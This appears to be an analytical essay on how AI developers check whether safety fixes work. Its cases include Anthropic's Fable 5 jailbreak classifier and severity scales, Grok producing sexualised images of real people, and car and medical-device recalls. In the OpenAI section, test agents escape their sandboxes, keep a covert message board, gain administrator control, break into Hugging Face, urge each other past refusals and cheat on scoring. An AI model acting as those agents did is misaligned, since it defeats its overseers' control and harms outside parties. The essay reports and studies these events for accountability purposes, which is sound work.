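Under the 3/n bound, supporting a claim of over 99% takes about 300 attempts with no failures, or about 470 with one failure. Anthropic does not give the number of attempts or describe how much they varied. If its engineers repeated Amazon's prompts, the figure applies to little beyond those prompts. Tests with new requests in the same style, on unfamiliar code, would be much stronger evidence.

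A precise block rate for the reported technique can be a poor guide to the product's overall protection, because attackers change their approach when something stops working. If attackers make 1,000 attempts, all with the reported technique, and the classifier blocks 99%, 10 succeed. If 800 of those attempts use variants instead, and the classifier blocks 70% of the variants, 240 of them succeed, along with 2 attempts using the old technique. The overall block rate is then about 76%. If the classifier blocked 95% of the variants, only 42 attempts in total would succeed. The published figure is the same in every case, so the missing block rate for variants matters more.

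There are some signs that the classifier covers more than Amazon's wording. Anthropic aimed it at the behaviour. The rise in false positives is a drawback, but it is also weak evidence of wider coverage, because a filter that recognised only a few phrases would rarely interrupt ordinary debugging. Experiments on other filters suggest that training on generated variants of a known attack helps a great deal against similar attacks, but Anthropic does not say whether it did this here.

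According to the Fable 5 safety report, as cited by CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed another jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. In its account of the fix, Anthropic doesn't say whether the new classifier stops that jailbreak. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, which is reassuring about broad attacks, but a narrow jailbreak like Amazon's would not have counted in its test.

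On the reported-case view, then, Anthropic fixed the failure. The whole-class view has a problem here that it didn't have in the case of the missed tablets. Advice to take a dangerous double dose is wrong for every patient, so a developer can try to eliminate it in every wording. But a request to repair code may come from the software's owner or from someone planning to attack it, so a filter that caught every variant would also block the owner.

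Better information about the user would help more than a stricter filter. Anthropic makes this point about high-risk security work in general, and it expects to block such work in Fable 5 until it can better limit access to trusted people. An adequate fix for this kind of failure may depend on account controls that let verified defenders keep the function while the public version stays restricted.

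### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June, the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published an early version at the start of July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from informational (CJS-0) through low, medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

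An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get a level.

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works at the first or second try |
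| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find |

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, scoring stops and it is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if they think the formula underestimates the danger, for example because the jailbreak works together with another open flaw.

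The floor helps prevent a company from arguing down an embarrassing total after the fact. It offers less protection earlier, because a company that scores a jailbreak of its own model also chooses the numbers that go into the total.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging tool. The flaw became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it that month, before any other tool could, would have received a serious rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is rated CJS-0, even though the model behaves the same way, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

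This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone fixing it, so a lower rating is not evidence of a repair. A rating can also rise when a developer releases a stronger model, because a technique that unlocked only routine skills in the old model may unlock rare ones in the new one. The developer should therefore score the technique again. If several companies leave the same weakness open, each could cite the others' models as proof that its own jailbreak adds little. Anthropic would reply that when many tools can find a flaw, defenders benefit from having one more.

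Software security has long used a comparable system, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from it and similar systems. In CVSS, a base score covers a flaw's lasting properties, and separate measures cover what changes over time. A jailbreak scale could likewise record how the model behaves separately from how much that behaviour currently helps an attacker. The record of behaviour would show whether a failure had come back, even if its severity had changed.

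The scale alone would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides could have used it and reached very different levels. By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything in the report, so the capability gain was zero and the jailbreak was CJS-0. If officials were right that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous skills, the other three axes would also count, and it would have received the full score for discoverability because the press had described the technique by then. With the scale, both sides would at least have known that they needed to test capability gain.

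By November the work had moved to a wider industry group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. Its three criteria (capability gain, scope and ease of deployment) closely resemble the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

### A response that matches the risk

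CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. It also has four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion.

| What the assessor asks | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the jailbreak add to what attackers can already do? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| On how many kinds of request does it work? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
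| How easily can other people get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it keep working in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is a valuable addition because a jailbreak that fails after one exchange helps much less with a serious cyberattack than one that lasts through hours of an agent's work.

The two plans differ more in who scores a jailbreak and how the score affects the response. Under the government process that CNAS wants, CAISI and the National Security Agency would test each jailbreak before officials chose a response. The options, from mildest to strongest, are patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people who have verified their identity, and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences. Anthropic's plan is less specific about responses. The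 company promises to begin preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to a power grid, and to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

In June the government went straight to the strongest measure on CNAS's list. The partial return of Mythos 5 for selected organisations two weeks later was close to verified access, CNAS's next step down. A patch would have been enough from the start if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak. Even if officials were right, verified access might have contained the risk without taking the model away from organisations that had passed a check. Testing the jailbreak on harder targets and on rival models could have shown which response was justified, and would probably have taken less time than the three-week shutdown.

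### The terms of the return

Anthropic made four commitments to the government. It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and let them test the safeguards before release. It will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response so they can test them independently. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and it will work with the government and other companies on a shared voluntary standard.

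In his letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He warned that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

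The promise to share new safeguards for testing is the most useful of these terms for judging a fix, because it lets someone other than the developer try to break the safeguards. But the published terms set no deadline for a fix, no minimum block rate and no requirement to test variants. The government can take the model offline again after a recurrence, but neither Anthropic nor its customers can tell from these terms how serious the recurrence would have to be. In *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Kahn (2026) describes the result as a licensing system that officials make up as they go along while denying that it exists.

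This kind of uncertainty gives a company good reason to block too much. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the possibility of another shutdown threatened those plans, as Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Wrongly blocking a coding request did little harm by comparison, and mostly to the user.

Outside pressure may also explain why Anthropic's reporting terms are more open for hacking jailbreaks than for biological and chemical weapons jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to the Fable 5 dispute, since the weapons risks do not appear less severe.

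### The biology filter in August

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company could have held the whole model back until it had a more precise filter, but that would have delayed every other use by weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes the repair. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier on examples based on the new rules. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people with lab results, symptoms and clinical questions, but work in virology,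 toxicology and molecular design still goes to the weaker model.

The update came about two months after launch, which suggests that a developer can start with a crude filter and refine it later. However, the 85% measures only how much less the classifier blocks. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figure for dangerous requests that get through. Without one, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop in blocking came from greater precision and how much from a looser filter.

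The same two figures would be enough to answer Moussouris's complaint about coding. In June, Anthropic also promised to reduce false positives in coding, but the August update covered only biology.

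## Two failures that continued after warnings: Grok's images and OpenAI's test agents

Fable 5 was offline or restricted while Anthropic repaired its safeguards, so its failures could do little harm. In two other cases from 2026, the developer knew of a failure, but the system kept running or restarted within days. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, restricted its Grok chatbot in one place while Grok continued to make sexualised images of real people elsewhere. At OpenAI, AI agents escaped their test environments several times before breaking into another company's systems.

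### How the images spread

xAI gave all Grok users tools for generating and editing images in December 2025. Grok also has an account on Musk's social network, X, and people soon found that they could send it someone's photo and ask it to undress the person. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images from that account. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of them, and most of those people were women. Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That would be about 400 images, though they were not necessarily all sexual, and a model's guess at a person's age is rough.

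Estimates of the total are much higher. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images alone at 23,000 or more. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), there were millions of sexualised images of adults and minors, and the companies took weeks to get the situation under control.

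The companies had notice within days. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from the Grok account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account belongs to the chatbot, so an employee may not have written the post. But Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January. The same day, a European Commission spokesman told reporters that Grok had generated such images before, according to Fortune (2026).

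xAI began by limiting the image tools to paying users. In a lawsuit that Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, describes, the state of Virginia later argued that this "simply made that generation profitable". A paying user is easier to identify, which may deter some people, but the restriction did nothing to change what Grok would produce for the rest.

On 14 January X announced a broader fix. Grok would stop generating sexualised images in public posts on X, and would also block them in places "where such content is illegal". X did not name those places, or say whether Grok would still generate the images for users elsewhere in private conversations or on its separate app and website.

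The protection from a block tied to local law also depends on the date. In the UK, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime in January, but creating one became a crime only on 6 February. Until the law changes, such a block gives the person in the photo no extra protection.

### Reuters' two rounds of tests

*Grok still produces sexualized images*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Irish Examiner, describes tests of the Grok chatbot after the announcement. Nine reporters in the US and the UK, six men and three women, gave Grok photos of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked it to show the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In most of the invented scenarios, the person was a friend, colleague or stranger who had not consented.

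| | 14–16 January | 27–28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 | 29 |
| Share | 82% | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases in the first round, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was especially vulnerable. In 17, they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Across the tests, Grok called a request inappropriate only seven times. Not all of its other failures to produce the requested image were refusals; they included error messages, no response and pictures of somebody else.

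The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of progress. With samples this small, a gap of that size would appear at least one time in ten even if nothing had changed, and the two rounds may not have used equally hard prompts. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether they had changed anything between the rounds. The evidence that the failure persisted is much stronger. Even allowing for chance, Grok was still complying with more than half of such requests two weeks after the announcement.

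Reuters had no comparable results from before 14 January, so its figures don't show how much the restrictions helped. The reporters did find that Grok's public account was producing far fewer images than before. X had therefore fixed the publicly visible part of the failure. On the reported-case view, that might count as a success, since most complaints were about public posts.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time, so xAI can't claim that nobody knows how to prevent the failure. xAI could reasonably have wanted a more permissive product, since a system that refuses every edit of this kind will sometimes frustrate a person who wants to see herself in a new swimsuit. But the reporters often stated that the subject had not consented, and a filter that read only the request could have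 blocked those cases with almost no effect on legitimate users.

Reuters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so its tests do not show how Grok handled the most serious requests, and many of the images may have been legal. But they were examples of the failure the company said it was addressing, since its January measures were supposed to stop edits that put real people in bikinis.

xAI repeatedly sent Reuters the same reply, "Legacy Media Lies". It did not dispute any particular result or offer a test of its own. In November, responding to new lawsuits, the company gave a fuller answer, which Rankin reports. It said that sexual images of minors and explicit images of real people without their consent had no place on X or in Grok, that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it acts against the accounts of users who try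 to get around its safeguards. Some users surely were malicious. In the Reuters tests, however, nobody had to get around anything.

### What the regulators asked for

The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) ordered the company on 16 January to stop creating, or helping others create, sexually explicit images of people without their consent and sexual images of anyone who appears to be under 18. It gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing in response. The demands apply to every version of Grok, so fixing only the public account would not satisfy them. However, swimsuit pictures like those Reuters obtained may not count as sexually explicit, so the demands may not cover them.

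A month later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped, and that xAI continued to let paying subscribers generate some sexualised content (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). He added that stopping would not excuse what the company had already done.

On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the network, and whether it should have sent the Commission a special risk report before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle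 argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related that X had to include it in its risk assessments. If the Commission agrees, a platform could no longer avoid assessing a chatbot by treating it as another company's product.

The Commission can act before it reaches a decision. The Law Society of Ireland's *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU* quotes the Commission's warning that it may impose interim measures "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service". The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes that the Commission could also accept commitments from X that remedy the shortcomings. Either would probably give outsiders a more exact description of the fix than X's announcement did.

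Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new measures "a welcome development" but continued to investigate. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that the UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography. An image that a chatbot makes for one user without searching the web generally falls outside the Act unless it is pornographic. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, which X's announcement had not covered either. The UK's data protection regulator has started its own investigation of both X and xAI.

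Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) records that on 14 October Ofcom set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making a finding. Ofcom had discovered that accounts with no proof of age could reach some pornography on X under particular conditions, a problem unrelated to the Grok reports, and X had immediately changed its system. Ofcom is now concentrating on X's duties over illegal content.

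| Authority | What it asks of the companies | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | Stop making and spreading the images, and confirm the steps taken | Still seeking confirmation in February 2026 |
| European Commission | Assess and reduce the risks of Grok on X, and report on them before deployment | Undecided in early December 2026 |
| Ofcom | Assess the risk of illegal content on X, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it quickly | Open, with no provisional finding by mid-October and an update due by the end of the year |

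None of the three has published a test that Grok would have to pass. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to block the site, but the size of a penalty doesn't determine what the company has to fix. Reuters came closer to a measurable standard when it tested Grok with 98 prompts and photographs of its own staff.

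Virginia and Oregon also sued on 23 November. The Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026) accuses the companies of promoting Grok and X as safe while failing to prevent the images. According to Rankin, Virginia's complaint alleges that X's January statements were misleading because the app and website could still produce the images. It also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks that the companies were slow to address.

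Virginia also alleges that Grok's published instructions told the model to "assume good intent" and placed few limits on sexual content. If that is right, part of the fault lay in the system prompt, which a developer can change within hours. Vergnolle cites reporting that Grok's team for preventing major harms had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could have edited the prompt but would have struggled to check every version of Grok afterwards.

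### The agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's failure happened inside the company, and much more is public about who knew what. OpenAI tests how dangerous a model's hacking skills are by running it as many separate agents in sandboxes, computers that are supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. It turns off some of the safeguards in customers' versions because they would hide what the model can do. In July 2026, agents on one of these tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. An unreleased research model carried out most of the break-in, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

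Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported an alert in June. OpenAI's August technical report traces the behaviour back to early May. OpenAI had given the agents access to a shared internal service so that they could install ordinary software. The agents used it both to escape and to communicate with each other.

| 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | What OpenAI changed |
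|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed | No alert listed | No change listed |
| 12–26 May | Agents left each other notes on the service, and some reached the internet | An internal team, in late May | No change listed |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator control of the service | A monitoring tool, then on-call staff | Nothing; the staff advised that the test need not stop |
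| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the service crash | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the known routes |
| 8–13 July | Agents rebuilt their message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which disclosed an intrusion on 16 July | Nothing before 19 July |
| 13–19 July | Agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers | A security alert on 19 July | Began stopping the tests, followed by wider changes |

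A team at OpenAI saw the message board in late May, and by the end of June the on-call staff had traced the 27 June alert to agents using the board and moving through the network. But the leaders who handled the crash in July did not know that the board existed or what it meant. They treated the crash as a security breach in one service, which it was, and repaired that service.

OpenAI's repair of the immediate flaw was reasonably quick and thorough. Within two days it had removed the shared login from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes and limited the requests agents could make. It also told the service's maker about the flaw. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way to leave messages and another way to reach the internet, and by 13 July they again had administrator credentials for the rebuilt service.

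The June failure soon recurred through a variant, and on a larger scale. On 19 July, agents again held administrator powers inside OpenAI's own systems, this time over computers that supported its research environments.

### Why closing the routes did not help

OpenAI's own analysis suggests that the July repair dealt with the routes the agents used but not their reasons for using them. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. In the May incidents, the agents' tasks depended on files they could not reach. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

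OpenAI could have known before July which tasks had never been solved, though not how much trouble they would cause. Removing all of them would have made the test worse, because a test of dangerous skills needs problems that current models can't solve yet. A smaller change would have been to give the agents an acceptable way to report that they were stuck, though nobody has shown that this would have been enough.

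The research model had been trained during the weeks when earlier agents had the message board and internet access. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced it. Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but did not change the model's weights, so the model still tended to look for a way out.

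The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Greenblatt (2026) reports that within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it. From public material about the test, they believed that it checked how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's internal version had no such check. A developer that watched only the scores would have missed the attack, much as OpenAI's user ratings did not reveal that GPT-4o had become too flattering.

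Outside evidence about the earlier warnings is thin. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a total of six days of work at OpenAI's offices. It states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions. But OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the May incidents, the June decision, the repair itself and the events of 19 July. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI for evidence of whether it responded well to what it knew.

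METR has since argued for broader inquiries. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR's proposals include examining whether particular training runs caused the misconduct and whether the developer's planned measures would reliably address the causes. METR accepts that such an inquiry could take weeks or months and would require deep access. For this incident, it would have to start in May.

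### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. It promised more isolated sandboxes, less internet access, tighter control of model weights and stricter requirements throughout development for alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). It is also centralising its incident response. This measure best fits the failure between May and July, when the people who had seen the message board and the people who could have stopped the tests did not have the same information. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

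OpenAI's main change to monitoring is to use much more computing power to read its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. When OpenAI ran its latest monitors over old training runs, they detected the rise in unauthorised messages between agents. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had just used what it learned from the investigation to make those monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so the old runs were not an independent test.

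OpenAI also concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have recognised the agents' conduct as unsafe. That may well be true, and it makes leaving them out of the test harder to defend. Removing a filter that blocks hacking makes sense when the purpose is to measure hacking, but a monitor that only alerts people does not interfere with the measurement, so OpenAI could have left one running.

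OpenAI responds in part that the rest of the industry has the same problem. It calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, points out that current models generally cheat on tests, and expects many outside models, including open ones, to have comparable hacking abilities soon. I think OpenAI is right about the risk, and that it was useful to publish so much detail for competitors to learn from. But this is a poor answer to questions about its own decisions, because other developers' models had no bearing on whether it should have stopped a test on 27 June or restarted one on 7 July. OpenAI partly accepts this, writing that in hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

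The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information in September, and the state sued the company in November.

GPT-6 Astra's clean result on OpenAI's test of whether a model accepts a refusal is relevant because the July agents also kept working around refusals. But the test involves one refusal by one other model, while the July agents encouraged each other. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to attack Hugging Face because the action seemed unauthorised, until another agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

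### Where each fix stopped

xAI's fix stopped at the edge of a product. The failure survived in another version, as it did in the pharmacy chain's app, but xAI controlled both versions of Grok and needed nobody's cooperation. The choice of where to stop also affected what outsiders could see. AI Forensics could count images on Grok's public account, but nobody outside the company can count the images that Grok makes in private. Complaints would probably have fallen after 14 January even if users had simply moved to the app.

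OpenAI's problem was that it had no fixed response to warnings. On-call staff get many alerts that turn out not to matter, and a company that stopped every test for each one would finish very few. But by the end of 27 June, the staff had investigated this alert and knew that agents were using a shared service to move through the network. With a rule written beforehand, for example that any confirmed escape stops all similar tests until someone senior has read the history, they would not have had to judge the alert's importance on the spot. The leaders who needed to know about the May observations would probably also have learned of them.

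Both cases are well known because they ended badly, so they support only limited conclusions about developers in general. Other companies may have stopped tests after similar alerts and prevented incidents that nobody heard of, or ignored such alerts and been lucky. The cases also don't show which of the two companies is worse. OpenAI published a dated account of its own mistakes and xAI has published nothing comparable, so OpenAI's failures look more detailed partly because it was more open about them. A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Reuters tests disprove the claim that X's January measures had stopped Grok from sexualising real people, and the events of 8 July disprove the claim that closing the known routes had made the tests safe to resume.

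Both companies could have learned the same things earlier from small trials. xAI could have tested each version of Grok in a single afternoon with prompts like those Reuters used, before X announced anything. OpenAI could have run its agents for a few days in a copy of the repaired environment that had no connection to real systems. On 7 July the agents took only about a day to find another way out.

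## How other industries decide whether a fix worked

Neither xAI nor OpenAI had to show an outsider that its fix worked before relying on it. Carmakers usually don't have to either, but a US regulator can later demand data and order a better repair. Medical device makers must check their own fixes and keep records for inspectors. Software security researchers have measured how often patches fail to fully fix a vulnerability.

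### Cars: a recall that the regulator can reopen

A carmaker that finds a safety defect in vehicles sold in the US must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tell the owners and fix the cars for free. This counts as a recall even if the fix is a software update installed remotely. If NHTSA later doubts that the fix is adequate, it can open an investigation called a "recall query".

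Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed, but the driver must watch the road. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles for a five-part software update meant to make misuse harder. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings but agreed to add warnings (Electrek, 2024).

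| Problem | Tesla's remedy |
|---|---|
| Drivers don't notice that automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that makes the car slow down more noticeably when this happens |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after repeated forced shut-offs |
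| Alerts are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in two models |

NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a recall query on 25 April 2024, the day the agency closed its original investigation. By then the agency knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the recall update. In nine, the car hit something in its path; in six, it lost grip on the road; and in five, the driver had accidentally cancelled the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

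Twenty crashes among two million cars don't show that the update failed, because nobody outside Tesla knew how many to expect without it. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures, including the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. It also asked whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the new features would prevent. Those answers would let NHTSA compare crash rates, which can't be done with public databases of AI incidents.

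NHTSA also had concerns that didn't depend on counting crashes. When its testers covered the driver-facing camera, they found no difference between the old and updated software in when warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers who turned it on could turn it off again, even while driving. NHTSA wanted to know why the recall didn't include Tesla's separate updates for skidding on wet roads and for certain high-speed collisions.

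Tesla has repeatedly said that Autopilot is for attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Insurance Journal (2024). That may affect who is to blame for a crash, but it can't excuse a remedy that leaves misuse just as easy, because the recall was meant to reduce misuse. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried "the least possible remedy".

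According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled vehicles by January 2026. That 98.8% completion rate is excellent for a recall, but it measures how many cars received the remedy, not whether the remedy works.

### A software fix for cars without drivers

Waymo's robotaxis are closer to AI models, since software makes the driving decisions. In autumn 2025, some of them stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car was blocking the school bus and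 should move.

Waymo identified the cause in October, tested a correction and installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers do. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from January 2026.

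In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and a query is not a finding (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

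The fact that most of the incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence against it than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and NHTSA opened its query about 50 weeks later. Suppose the cars had 10 incidents a week before the fix and 2 a week afterwards, and NHTSA counted throughout. There would be 90 incidents before the fix and 100 after, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 80%. The later incidents do show that the failure continued, although Waymo had named a cause, tested its correction and updated every car. Perhaps there was a second cause, or the correction didn't cover every situation. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the later incidents.

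NHTSA had also treated the first reported incident as a sign of a wider problem. When it opened the original investigation, it judged that similar incidents had likely happened already, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A developer that receives one report of bad tablet advice could likewise consider how many questions its chatbot answers and judge whether it has likely given similar advice before.

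The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure the cars would obey the law. Waymo took a similar precaution over a different fault in 2026. It restricted freeway driving while it looked for the root causes, then began lifting the restriction nine days after it started installing a fix, according to another recall report published by NHTSA. Restricting one function protects people during a repair without suspending the whole service.

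NHTSA doesn't require a fix to be perfect. In 2026, after software updates, it closed an investigation into a Tesla feature for moving the car remotely because incidents were rare and minor (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). It also closed an investigation into a loss of power steering after Tesla corrected the fault with a software recall (Quartz, 2026).

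### Medical devices: checking the fix for harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to follow a process called corrective and preventive action. Since February 2026, its rule has relied on ISO 13485, an international standard. A firm that finds a fault must determine the cause, decide what would stop the fault from returning, take that action, and document it. The firm must also verify that the action hasn't made the device less safe or stopped it from meeting other requirements, and review whether the action worked. Preventive action means looking for the causes of faults that haven't happened yet.

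Quality engineers distinguish between a correction, which fixes a fault, and a corrective action, which removes its cause. If a pump has a cracked casing, replacing the casing is a correction, while changing the mould that produces weak casings is a corrective action.

In April 2017, the FDA sent Abbott a warning letter over a failure to make these checks. Abbott had recently bought St. Jude Medical, which made implanted heart devices and a home monitor that communicates with them. In August 2016, an outside report had described security weaknesses in these products. St. Jude assessed the risk and made a correction, but did both outside its own corrective action process. The FDA found that the firm had not confirmed that the root cause was fully investigated, or that anyone had checked whether the correction worked and did not harm the devices.

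In its letter, the FDA objected that the firm lacked the evidence to know whether the correction had worked, which is close to the sound-process view of an AI fix. The letter doesn't show that the correction failed. The outside report could have come from a rival or a critic with something to gain, but the firm still had to investigate it properly.

Checking whether a fix causes harm is especially important when people depend on the device. In August 2017 the FDA approved another security update, for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers in the US. Experience with earlier updates suggested that 0.003% of devices would stop working completely and 0.023% would lose their settings, or about 14 and 107 devices if every patient had the update. The FDA published these rates and advised doctors to discuss the risks and benefits with each patient. Anthropic gave no figure for how often Fable 5's new classifier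 blocks harmless coding requests.

### Software security: attacking the patch

Google's Project Zero team looks for unknown flaws in widely used software and studies "zero-days", flaws that attackers exploit before a patch exists. In *Déjà vu-lnerability* (2021), Maddie Stone reported that 6 of the 24 zero-days detected in 2020 were closely related to flaws already made public. In the first half of 2022, the team counted 18 zero-days, and at least 9 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of those were variants of zero-days from 2021.

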